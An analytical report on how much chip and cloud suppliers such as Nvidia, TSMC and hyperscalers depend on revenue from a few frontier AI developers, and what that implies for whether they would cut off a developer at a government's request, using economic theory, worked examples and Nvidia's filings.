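# Revenue concentration of chip and cloud suppliers on a few frontier AI buyers

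## How chips and computing power reach frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training these models and running them for users takes data centres with many thousands of specialised processors. Developers get this computing power through a chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the processors, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each one. Assemblers build the servers, and cloud companies rent out the computing power.

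Suppose a government, or another body concerned with AI safety, judges a developer's next model too dangerous to continue with, but the developer carries on. The government asks the developer's cloud provider, which gets a fifth of its revenue from the developer, to cut off access to its machines. It might also ask Nvidia to keep new chips out of the developer's hands. Whether either supplier agrees depends largely on whether it faces a request, which it may decline, or a binding order, meaning a legal prohibition with penalties. If the supplier has a choice, the revenue it would lose is an obvious reason to refuse. Measuring that revenue means first working out who pays whom.

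### Following the money

For example, a developer might agree to rent computing power for five years at $20 a year, or $100 in all. The cloud provider first has to buy the servers, which cost $60. The remaining $40 of rent has to cover buildings, electricity, interest and profit. The server assembler pays $50 of its $60 to Nvidia for processors and networking equipment.

Nvidia keeps most of what it gets. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so only about a quarter of the $50, some $12.50, goes on the cost of what it sold. In Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report it filed with the US securities regulator for the quarter to April, that cost consists mainly of wafer fabrication, packaging, testing, memory and boards, with smaller items such as tariffs and shipping. TSMC and the memory makers therefore share something less than $12.50. (Only Nvidia's margin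 in this example is a real figure. The rest are round numbers to show the mechanism.)

The sales in this example total as much as $222.50: $100 at the cloud provider, $60 at the assembler, $50 at Nvidia and up to $12.50 at suppliers further back in the chain. The developer pays only $100, but some of that money is counted more than once because each company correctly records its own sales. A developer's shares of revenue at different levels of the chain therefore cannot be added together. If it accounts for 20% of a cloud provider's revenue and 15% of Nvidia's, the two figures cannot be combined into 35%, because they describe overlapping spending and are measured against different totals.

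The timing of revenue also differs, because Nvidia books its $50 when it ships the hardware, while the cloud provider earns its $100 over five years. During a building boom, chip sales far exceed rental income, and a developer's share of Nvidia's revenue this year reflects machines that the developer will mostly pay for later. If that developer loses access in the third year, Nvidia has usually been paid for the installed chips and risks losing the next order, while the cloud provider risks losing two or three years of rent on machines it has already bought.

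Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and spending on those bypasses Nvidia's processors but still reaches manufacturers and memory makers. Some money also flows from Nvidia back to cloud providers and AI developers. In April 2026 Nvidia had $30 billion of commitments to rent cloud services, mainly for its own research, and it was investing in AI developers that might use its products through the cloud.

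### Customers in the accounts

Nvidia's direct customers buy from the company, while its indirect customers get its products through a direct customer. Nvidia lists server manufacturers, distributors, cloud providers and AI model makers among its direct customers. It also lists cloud providers and model makers among its indirect customers, because the same company may buy some machines from Nvidia and others from an assembler.

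A large direct customer is not necessarily a large user of chips. It may be an assembler that passes the hardware on within weeks. Nvidia does not name these buyers, and EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* does not identify the customer. End customers can also be in a different region from the direct buyer. In *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, Nvidia estimated that 76% of data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

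A developer that rents computing power is one step further from the chipmaker, since it buys time on processors rather than the processors themselves. Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It did not name the company or give a figure. The machines behind that spending could also count towards both an assembler's share of revenue as a direct customer and a cloud provider's share as an indirect one, so the percentages Nvidia discloses can overlap.

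The end-user share matters most for the question of withholding. It is the part of a supplier's revenue that ultimately comes from one developer's spending, including spending that passes through intermediaries. Suppliers' accounts don't report this share directly. Nvidia itself estimates its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and outsiders have less information.

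Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Both get Nvidia's latest hardware early. The new Vera Rubin systems were shipping to Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's November filing.

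Nvidia now divides its data-centre revenue along similar lines, with $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers in that quarter and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The second figure also depends partly on the big developers, since one that rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave would presumably add to both figures.

Backlog is a forward-looking measure of revenue that a company has under contract but has not yet earned. Accounts report it as "remaining performance obligations". It is useful for cloud providers, whose customers sign for years at a time, but nearly useless for Nvidia. In April 2026 Nvidia reported $2.6 billion of such revenue from contracts longer than a year, compared with sales of $81.6 billion in that quarter alone. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers were $390 billion in the November filing, up from $279 billion.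 Nvidia has thus promised to buy a great deal without long contracts of matching size from its customers, so its small backlog does not mean that its exposure is small.

### New chips and running services

A supplier can withhold computing power in two quite different ways, by refusing to deliver new chips or by suspending a computing service that is already running.

Cutting off the supply of new chips would affect an AI developer slowly. If TSMC stopped supplying Nvidia, Nvidia would still have stock to sell. In April 2026 it held $25.8 billion of inventory, against a quarterly cost of revenue of $20.5 billion. Finished goods made up $9.2 billion of the inventory, enough to last about six weeks at that rate, and the rest was raw material and work in progress. Servers already with assemblers and cloud providers would keep arriving for some time after that, and the developer would keep the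 machines it already had access to.

A developer cut off from new chips could keep using its present machines but could not expand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites data showing that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023. If competitors kept up that pace, a developer that started level with them would have roughly half their training power after six months and a quarter after a year. That would seriously harm its business, but it would not affect models it had already trained and would have little effect on a training run already under way.

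Suspending access to chips can take effect immediately. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip can generally stop others from using it, usually by revoking access in software, or more crudely by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates closing a customer's account as highly feasible and notes that cloud providers already do it widely.

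Providers also have options short of closing the account. They can limit a customer's computing power, and Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell a large training run from the everyday work of answering users. A provider might then halt the training and leave the rest of the service running, losing only part of the customer's payments. The size of that loss is hard to estimate. Sastry and colleagues collect estimates from around 2019 to 2021 in which running models, rather than training them, took between 60% and 90% of AI computing at Google, Nvidia and Amazon, but those figures are old and cover whole companies, and a frontier developer's mix may be very different. Identifying one dangerous model among several is harder, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not do it without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

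| Supplier | Can it refuse new supply? | Can it suspend a running service? | Who else would feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Yes, by declining to add capacity | Yes | The developer's own users |
| Server assembler | Yes, to the cloud provider | No | Other tenants of that cloud |
| Nvidia | Yes, to assemblers and clouds | Not for chips it has sold | Other tenants, unless the cloud agrees to keep chips from one developer |
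| TSMC and memory makers | Yes, to chip designers | No | Most of the designer's customers |

A refusal to supply is slower and less selective further back in the chain. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, and those processors are not assigned to OpenAI or Anthropic when they leave the factory. To cut off one developer, TSMC would need Nvidia's help, and Nvidia would need a promise from the cloud providers about whom they will serve. The cloud provider is the only supplier in the table that can act quickly against one developer by itself. That could change if chips had built-in controls that let someone other than the owner restrict their use remotely after the sale. Sastry and colleagues include "hardware-based remote enforcement" among the ideas they explore.

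Even a cloud provider has limited power over a developer that rents from several providers, because the developer can try to move its work when one of them suspends service. Heim and colleagues worry that developers could evade rules by splitting their work across providers. How well a move would go depends on how much spare capacity the other providers have. In early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of computing power.

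### Developers that rent and developers that own

All of this assumes that the supplier and the developer are separate companies. The assumption fits OpenAI and Anthropic reasonably well, since they have relied mostly on rented machines. It doesn't fit Meta, which operates data centres mainly for its own use, or Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs its own data centres and sells cloud services from them. Asking Google to suspend service to Google DeepMind would mean asking it to stop its own project.

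Heim and colleagues want their proposed rules to also cover companies that supply their own computing, so that a company could not avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. This would bind Google by law, but it would not create an independent supplier that could refuse to serve it. Outside suppliers can mostly withhold only new chips and memory from developers like Google, and doing so involves delays.

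A developer that now rents servers may start to buy its own. Nvidia lists AI model makers among its direct customers, which suggests that some already do. A cloud provider cannot switch off servers that a developer owns and keeps in its own building.

### Suppliers as a point of control

The hope that suppliers might restrain a developer comes from work on "compute governance", the use of computing power to regulate AI. Sastry and colleagues, who made the fullest early case for it, argued that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas computing hardware can be detected, counted and withheld from a particular user. The hardware also comes from very few companies. By their figures, TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and a single Dutch firm,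 ASML, made the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

Heim and colleagues applied the idea to the cloud. They compared cloud providers to banks, which are legally required to identify their customers, keep records and sometimes block a transaction. Cloud providers could do the same for large AI projects and, as a last resort, deny access to a developer that broke the rules. But they said the US government would need new powers before it could make providers halt a training run. They wrote less about providers that receive only a request to halt one.

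The argument from concentration in both papers is mainly about sellers. With few sellers, a regulator has few companies to deal with, and a developer refused by one has few alternatives. Dependence on a handful of frontier developers is concentration among buyers, which may have the opposite effect, because a seller with few large buyers loses more when it turns one away. Sastry and colleagues argue that the small number of frontier developers makes the supply chain easier to govern. That is surely right for monitoring, but much less clear for withholding, because the supplier has to give up the customer's money.

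Heim and colleagues come closest to this problem when they discuss providers with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Both sides profit from rapid progress, so they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The proposed remedies include outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and limits on the partnerships. Limits on partnerships would not address a cloud provider that owned no part of a developer but could be just as reluctant to cut it off because it was a large enough customer.

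## Theory: what refusing a large customer costs a supplier

How much a supplier fears losing a large customer depends on how much revenue the customer brings in and whether anyone else would buy the same thing. Economists and sociologists studied this first for trading countries and later for companies.

### Trade as a source of power

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives countries power over one another, because any government can stop goods at its own border. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2024) interprets him as tracing this power to dependence and asymmetry. The threatened country must need the trade, and need it more than the country making the threat. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2% of the neighbour's imports. The neighbour could probably find other sellers, but the small country would struggle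 to find other buyers, so it has good reason to give way in a dispute even if the neighbour never closes the border.

A cloud provider with one very large customer is in a position like the small country's. But the customer needs the provider too, and Liu and Yang have evidence on which kind of dependence matters more. They built a model in which countries plan their trade in advance and a dispute may break out when it is too late to switch partners easily. They then measured power between pairs of countries over 20 years, mainly by the share of one country's imports that came from the other, and compared it with diplomatic contacts in a database of 19 million events. Countries negotiated more when power between them became more unequal. Contacts rose much more with dependence on imports than with dependence on export markets. In the model, too, losing supply has a large, direct cost for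 a buyer, much larger than the cost to a seller of losing a market.

If that held for computing power, a cut-off would hurt a developer more than its supplier. However, the sellers in the model are competitive firms that make no profit in equilibrium, which is presumably part of why they lose so little when they lose a market. Nvidia has a high gross margin, so it loses a great deal on any sale it cannot replace.

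### Dependence between companies

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson gave the definition of dependence that most later work uses. One party depends on another more when it cares more about what the other provides, and less when it can get the same thing elsewhere. By this definition, a developer's power over its supplier is the supplier's dependence on the developer. Emerson measured power by the resistance one side could overcome in the other, and he thought it existed even when nobody was using it. A developer may therefore never need to threaten its cloud provider, because the provider's managers can work out for themselves what they would lose by refusing.

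Emerson also described ways for the weaker party to correct the imbalance. A supplier could decide that it wants the developer's money less, or it could find other customers. It could make the developer need it more, for example by offering hardware that suits the developer's software unusually well, or join with other suppliers so that the developer cannot buy elsewhere. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a different reaction, in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. This leaves the dependence unchanged. At a cloud company, for example, managers might gradually come to believe that their largest customer's models are safe.

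Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied Emerson's idea to whole organisations, in what became resource dependence theory. Jaquette's lecture slides, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list the factors that Pfeffer and Salancik thought determine dependence: the importance of the resource, the other side's discretion over it, and the lack of alternatives. Importance has two parts, relative magnitude and criticality. For a supplier, relative magnitude is the customer's share of its sales. Criticality depends on whether the organisation could keep functioning without the resource, or without the market for its output, according to a definition from Pfeffer and Salancik quoted in Nienhüser (2008), *Resource Dependence Theory*.

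Revenue share thus measures only one part of one factor. Two suppliers might each get 20% of their revenue from the same developer, but losing that revenue could give one a bad year and make the other default on its debts. Discretion can also differ. A developer with a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, cannot easily punish a supplier by leaving, but it would be unlikely to keep paying if the supplier cut off its service.

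Pfeffer and Salancik had some evidence that dependence changes behaviour. They asked Israeli managers how much return they would give up to invest in a government-created development area. Managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more. American defence contractors that relied more on government business also replied more favourably to women looking for jobs, as affirmative action law encouraged. Both results are correlations, and what these firms gave up was small compared with a fifth of their revenue.

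In both studies the dependent firms were doing what a government wanted. A cloud provider that sells heavily to the government might therefore grant a request it could legally decline, even if it lost some of a developer's business. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, consider such conflicts between outside demands the theory's most distinctive and most neglected part. They examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and found that most mentioned it only in passing. When researchers used the theory to predict mergers, alliances and board appointments, the predictions largely held up. Nienhüser also considers the theory well confirmed but notes that Pfeffer and Salancik never systematically worked out when a firm complies with a demand and when it resists.

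### When both sides need each other

Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between two parties' power over each other, and "cohesion" as the average of their dependence. An invented scale of dependence from 0 to 10 shows why both matter. If a supplier and a developer each score 2, neither has an advantage and either would lose little by leaving. If each scores 8, there is still no advantage, but both would lose a lot from a break. If the supplier scores 6 and the developer 9, the supplier has the advantage but still has a lot to lose by using it.

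Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argued that resource dependence theory had blurred the distinction between mutual dependence and imbalance of power. They studied mergers across industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000 and found that mutual dependence encouraged mergers while imbalance discouraged them. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain their reasoning, a weaker firm would like to absorb the partner that constrains it, but it can overcome the partner's resistance only if the partner needs it too. Suppliers and developers that need each other may likewise form closer ties, perhaps by buying shares in each other, though a minority stake is a much weaker tie than a merger.

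Gulati and Sytch surveyed the purchasing relationships of two large US carmakers. The carmakers did better in relationships where both sides were more dependent, partly because the firms worked together more and exchanged better information. They did worse where they held the advantage over the supplier. Gulati and Sytch also cite an earlier study of American furniture dealers, in which powerful suppliers were much less likely to pressure dealers with whom they had close ties. This makes it doubtful that a supplier able to cut off a developer would do so. But the furniture suppliers were pressing dealers over margins and sales quotas for their own gain, and a government's safety warning might outweigh close ties. Crook, Craighead and Autry (2017) note in *Hold Back or Held Back?* that researchers know less about when stronger firms should not or cannot use their power than about how they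 use it.

### The printing press

Unlike the discussion above, *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives an example with figures for calculating what a refusal costs. A printing press owner charges a publisher $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

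The owner makes no profit but would still lose $4,000 a day by turning away the first publisher, because only the running costs stop and the press still has to be paid for. Serving the second publisher would bring back $2,000 after running costs, so the resale fraction, the part of the lost income that a supplier recovers by selling to others, is 50%. Dividing the second publisher's price by the first's gives 64%, which is too high because it ignores the running costs. With no second publisher, the owner would have to move the press and would recover only 25%.

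Klein and colleagues focused on the remaining $2,000 because it exposes the owner to pressure. The first publisher could break its promise and offer little more than $3,500, and the owner would still be better off accepting. They called this sum an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning income that depends on one particular customer and that the customer can therefore try to take. A supplier that refuses such a customer loses this sum each day.

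The press owner can also put pressure on the newspaper publisher. A threat to withdraw the press is credible even if it would break the contract, because a newspaper cannot wait for a court to rule. Book publishers have less to fear because they can plan ahead and use presses anywhere in the country. An AI developer answering millions of users is more like the newspaper, while one with a training run that could wait a few months is closer to the book publisher.

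### A decision rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for AI suppliers. "Refusing" here always means refusing the customer, not the government.

Cost of refusing = G × T × (1 − r) + E + Q + S + D

The supplier refuses if this cost is less than P + H.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G: yearly gross profit | What the customer pays in a year, minus the cost of what the supplier sells it |
| T: duration | The number of years for which the supplier loses the customer |
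| r: resale fraction | The part of the lost income that the supplier recovers by selling to others |
| E: losses on shares | The fall in value of any stake the supplier holds in the customer |
| Q: guarantees called | What the supplier must pay the customer's lenders or landlords if the customer does not |
| S: stranded commitments | Costs that the supplier cannot cancel and that no new customer covers |
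| D: damages | Compensation to the customer for breach of contract |
| P: expected penalty | The penalty for continuing to serve, times the probability of having to pay it |
| H: expected harm from continuing | The supplier's own loss in a disaster, times the amount by which refusing makes the disaster less likely |

The press owner's case shows why stranded commitments need their own term. If the cost of the press counts as a cost of sales, his gross profit is zero, and his whole loss comes from having to keep paying for the press. A cloud provider has the same problem with its servers, while a chipmaker that has not yet made the chips can avoid much of it.

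The duration of the loss depends on whether the customer returns. A three-month suspension costs three months' profit if the developer comes back, and several years' profit if it leaves for good. The resale fraction is an average over this period, since a supplier may find few buyers in the first month and many by the end of the year.

If the government only makes a request, P is close to zero unless it can retaliate in some other way, such as by buying less. A binding order raises P. It probably also reduces D, since courts do not usually award damages against a company for obeying the law.

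Reputation is harder to include. Klein and colleagues note that companies often keep promises because breaking them would lose future business. Other customers might see a cut-off as a broken promise and move some of their work elsewhere, which would add to the cost of refusing. Nienhüser argues that when an organisation gives in to outside demands, others conclude that it yields to pressure and make more demands. A supplier might therefore resist a first request that it could easily meet, to avoid encouraging more.

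### Equal shares, opposite choices

Two hypothetical suppliers each have $100 billion of yearly revenue, including $20 billion from the same developer. One sells chips and has a waiting list. The other rents out data centres that it built for this developer, owns some of the developer's shares and has guaranteed some of its debts. A government asks both to stop supplying the developer for a year, after which it would return as a customer. Each supplier faces an expected $5 billion in penalties and harm if it continues.

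| $ billion | Chip seller | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gross profit from the developer | 14 | 6 |
| Resale fraction | 90% | 20% |
| Gross profit lost after resale | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Stranded commitments | 0 | 8 |
| Losses on shares | 0.5 | 3 |
| Guarantees called | 0 | 2 |
| Damages | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Cost of refusing** | **2.0** | **18.8** |
| Expected penalty and harm from continuing | 5 | 5 |
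| Choice | Refuses the developer | Keeps serving it |

After the developer leaves, the supplier still has $10 billion a year in depreciation and lease costs. New tenants cover a fifth of that, leaving $8 billion a year in stranded commitments.

The chip seller earns more than twice as much from the developer as the cloud provider does, but refusing would cost it much less, so profit share is no better than revenue share as a guide to the cost of refusing. The chip seller's choice depends on how much of the lost business its waiting list could replace. If demand weakened and it could replace less than about 69%, refusing would cost more than $5 billion and it would keep selling. The cloud provider would keep serving the developer even if it could relet every machine at the same price, because the shares, guarantees and damages alone would cost it $6 billion.

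### When a rival can take the sale

So far each supplier has decided alone. Now suppose two suppliers, A and B, both serve a developer whose project is dangerous. Each earns 10 from the developer, or 7 from other customers if it refuses. If only one refuses, the other takes over part of its business and earns 14. The project stops only if both refuse. If it continues, each supplier bears an expected harm of 5.

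If A were the only supplier, it would refuse, because serving would leave it with 10 − 5 = 5 and refusing would leave it with 7. With a rival in the market, the results are as follows, with A's result first in each pair.

| | B serves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A serves** | 5, 5 | 9, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 9 | 7, 7 |

If supplier B serves the customer, supplier A gets 5 by serving and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 9 by serving and 7 by refusing. A does better by serving in either case, and so does B. Both therefore serve and get 5 each, although they would get 7 each if both refused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A supplier that refuses alone loses the sale and bears the same risk as before.

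Now a government orders both suppliers to stop, with an expected penalty of 6 for any supplier that carries on.

| | B serves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A serves** | −1, −1 | 3, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 3 | 7, 7 |

Refusing is now better for each supplier whatever the other does, and both end up with 7, more than they had without the order. Suppliers in this position might quietly welcome being forced. The penalty only has to exceed 3 here, the most a supplier can gain by serving, so it can be less than the full amount the developer pays.

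An order that binds only A is much less useful, because A stops and gets 2, B takes over the business and gets 9, and the project goes on. B could fall outside the order if it were in another country or if the order covered only one kind of supplier.

A rival's spare capacity matters as well. Suppose A's and B's machines are all full, so neither can take over any of the other's business. A supplier that goes on serving the customer alone then earns 10 instead of 14, which leaves it with 5 after the harm, less than the 7 it would get by refusing too. Each supplier is now willing to refuse if it is confident that the other will, so a credible promise from both could work without a penalty. Emerson had this kind of coalition in mind, although competitors that agree to boycott a customer may have trouble with competition law. With ten suppliers instead of two, such a promise would be harder to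 arrange and a single defector could undo it.

### Managers, shareholders and catastrophes

The rule treats a supplier as one person who adds up the company's gains and losses, but in practice managers decide, and their interests may differ from the company's. A sales chief whose bonus depends on this year's revenue is hurt immediately by the loss of a large customer, but may have left the company before any harm from serving that customer occurs. Nienhüser reports Pfeffer and Salancik's view that departments gain power within an organisation by dealing with its critical problems, and that a dominant department may not want to publicise changes that threaten its position. In a cloud company, the team that looks after the largest developer could become such a department, and it might also be the first to hear about a dangerous project. Pfeffer and Salancik also thought that powerful outsiders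 influence who gets an organisation's top jobs.

Managers could also have personal reasons to refuse. An executive who might be prosecuted risks more than a fine on the company, and some executives may refuse because they think it is right.

Shareholders may be impatient. An expected harm of $10 billion in five years is equivalent to a loss of about $6.2 billion today for an investor who discounts at 10% a year, and only $2.7 billion for one who discounts at 30%. But impatience may matter less than whether investors think the customer will come back. If the market values a company at 25 times its yearly profit, a one-off loss of $1 billion should reduce its value by about $1 billion, while a permanent loss of $1 billion a year would reduce it by $25 billion. A chief executive who could persuade investors that a suspension was temporary would find it much easier to agree to one.

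The remaining objection is that a supplier is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe that would destroy it too. If refusing did make a catastrophe less likely, even a small reduction in the odds could justify the cost. Suppose each of the two suppliers in the example is worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe would wipe out all of that value, and there is no penalty. The chip seller should then refuse if doing so makes the catastrophe at least 0.2 percentage points less likely. For the cloud provider, the threshold is about 1.9 points.

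These thresholds are still far too high from society's point of view, because a company's shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, however many other people suffer. An investor who owns shares in every company has more to lose. If the whole stock market is worth $100 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy it, that investor should want the chip seller to refuse even if refusing lowers the risk by only 0.002 points. The managers and their families would also have to live through the catastrophe, and share prices don't reflect that harm.

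But exposure to a catastrophe encourages a supplier to refuse only if refusing makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival would immediately replace the supplier, H is close to zero even if the supplier expects a catastrophe. Managers may also disagree with the government about how dangerous the project is. Gulati and Sytch cite psychological research in which people who depended heavily on a relationship tended to interpret their partner's ambiguous behaviour favourably. Evidence about an unfinished AI model will often be ambiguous, and the suppliers that depend most on the developer may be the most inclined to believe its assurances.

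## Company accounts: Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

Chipmakers' accounts show who pays for the chips, which is rarely the AI developer that uses them. Nvidia's filings still contain enough detail for a rough estimate of how much of its revenue depends on one developer. That estimate can then be extended to Nvidia's suppliers, TSMC and the memory makers.

### Nvidia's direct customers

US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. In the quarter to April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue, a total of 54%, or about $44 billion. For the next quarter, to July, Nvidia (2026) reported only one direct customer above the 10% threshold, at 16%.

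| Period | Nvidia's revenue ($ billion) | Direct customers with 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | 44.1 | 16%, 14% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 46.7 | 23%, 16% |
| Both quarters of 2025 | 90.8 | 20%, 15% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | 21%, 17%, 16% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | 16% |
| Both quarters of 2026 | 177.8 | 16%, 15%, 13% |

Nvidia's reported dependence on its biggest buyers fell sharply between the April and July quarters of 2026. The buyer that accounted for 21% of sales in the April quarter paid about $17.1 billion. If it had also been the buyer with 16% in the July quarter, it would have paid another $15.4 billion, bringing its share of half-year sales to 18%. But no customer had more than 16% for the half-year, so this buyer must have dropped below 10% in the July quarter, to less than $9.6 billion, while Nvidia's total sales grew by 18%.

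A company that runs AI data centres is unlikely to halve its need for chips in three months during a building boom. More likely, the buyer had bunched its orders or the chips reached the same users by another route.

Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters gives some evidence for a change of route. Subtracting the July quarter from the half-year gives $12.0 billion from Taiwanese buyers in the April quarter, or 14.7% of revenue, and much less from any other region outside the United States. The smallest of the three large customers accounted for 16% of revenue, so all three must have been American. In the July quarter, sales to Taiwanese buyers more than doubled to $27.0 billion, while sales to American buyers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion.

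The half-year shares also imply that the buyer with 16% in the July quarter was one of the same three American companies. The $27.0 billion from Taiwan must then have come from at least three buyers, each with less than 10% of Nvidia's revenue. Most of the large contract server assemblers are in Taiwan, and most of what Nvidia sells to Taiwanese companies for data centres ends up with customers in the United States and Europe. American cloud companies may have bought fewer chips directly that quarter and more of them inside finished servers from Taiwan. In that case, Nvidia's list of large customers became shorter with little change in who was using the chips.

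The three American buyers could be assemblers too, since Dell and Supermicro both build servers, or they could equally be cloud companies. Nvidia notes that some direct customers complete their own systems or hire an integrator to do it, so a company such as Microsoft or Meta might appear in the accounts as a direct customer.

The percentages don't measure any developer's share in either case. Suppose a developer rents from four cloud companies, which buy their servers in equal amounts from eight assemblers. The developer could be responsible for 12% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1.5% through each assembler. It would not appear in the accounts, and neither would the assemblers unless their purchases for other customers took them past 10%. An assembler with 21% might also sell mostly to clouds with no frontier developers as tenants.

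To keep chips from one developer, Nvidia would need the cooperation of companies that each account for up to a fifth of its sales, and those companies would lose business too.

### Hyperscalers and other buyers

Nvidia's revenue split by type of buyer looks more reassuring. In the July quarter, hyperscale customers, which Nvidia defines as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, brought in $48.7 billion, while "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" customers brought in $40.3 billion. Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (2026), a Fortune newsletter, treats the split as a rebuttal to fears of an AI bubble.

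The second group's actual share of data-centre revenue was 45% in that quarter and, based on secwatch.observer's figures, 44% in the October quarter. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said she expected the group to "represent roughly half" of the data-centre business.

Nvidia has also changed which customers it counts as hyperscale. For its April quarter, it first reported $37.9 billion from hyperscale customers and $37.4 billion from the rest. Three months later it moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because the company had changed its business model, and it restated the split as $43.1 billion and $32.2 billion. The difference of about $5.2 billion is Nvidia's revenue from that company in the quarter, or 6% of total revenue. The same subtraction for the April quarter of 2025 gives $4.7 billion, or 11% of revenue.

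This is a rare case in which readers can work out from Nvidia's accounts how much a single company bought through all channels. Moving one company reduced the second group's share from 50% to 43%, so the apparent balance between the two groups depends a good deal on how companies are classified.

A more serious problem is that the second group consists largely of cloud companies whose customers are unknown. Kress said that, among ordinary businesses running Nvidia's hardware on their own premises, the car industry had bought $8 billion worth over the previous twelve months, and finance, manufacturing and health care together had bought $7 billion. That makes $15 billion in a year, whereas the whole second group brought in $72.5 billion in six months.

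Neoclouds probably account for most of the rest. Kress expected them to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. (The industry measures AI data centres by the electric power they can supply to computers, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) She put Nvidia's potential revenue at $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell, the generation it mainly sold in 2026, so five new gigawatts would be worth up to $125 billion. The group's entire revenue for the nine months to October was $120 billion.

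Some neocloud tenants are start-ups or government-backed national projects. Others are hyperscalers, which rent from neoclouds when their own data centres are full. Nvidia cited these rentals as one reason for the second group's growth in the July quarter. OpenAI's work might therefore run on a machine that Microsoft rents from a neocloud. The neocloud would have bought the machine from an assembler, which would have bought the processors from Nvidia. Nvidia would record the sale outside the hyperscale group, although Microsoft and OpenAI are both among the largest companies in the industry.

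The hyperscale figure mixes chips that developers use themselves with chips they rent out. Google and Meta train their own frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon buy chips partly for their own products and partly to serve OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of ordinary customers. A shift in Nvidia's revenue between hyperscale and other customers is therefore weak evidence of whether Nvidia depends more or less on frontier developers.

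### The developers in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's filing for the July quarter names OpenAI as a tenant whose rent Nvidia has agreed to partly guarantee. The filing's discussion of revenue concentration mentions only one developer, an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that brought in a "meaningful amount" of revenue in both the quarter and the half-year. Nvidia had said the same for the April quarter, and gave no figure either time. The company is very probably OpenAI, which describes itself with the same phrase.

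Nvidia does not define "meaningful". It says that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. A company that only rents time on the chips is not clearly an indirect customer, which may be why Nvidia describes this one separately and gives no percentage. OpenAI could be responsible for more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue without falling under the 10% rule.

On the August call, Kress said that "the AI labs for which we expect to leverage our balance sheet" would contribute roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Leveraging the balance sheet means supporting the labs financially, for example by investing in them or guaranteeing part of their rent. Fortune (2026) omitted the limit to labs Nvidia expects to support, and reported the forecast as if it covered AI labs in general.

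Google DeepMind and Meta need no financial help from Nvidia, so their purchases fall outside the 25%. Kress also said that one of the labs Nvidia supports had secured substantial Nvidia capacity without its help. She expected the other 75% of the business to come from customers that have strong credit ratings or are backed by a company that does. That 75% would seem to include chips that OpenAI uses in a data centre Microsoft paid for. On this reading, the 25% leaves out much of what even the supported labs use, and the share of Nvidia's revenue that depends on all frontier developers must be well above 25%.

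Her wording could also be read more narrowly, to mean that the quarter covers everything the supported labs buy. Either way, it covers several companies. She named OpenAI and mentioned "another frontier AI lab", and there may be more.

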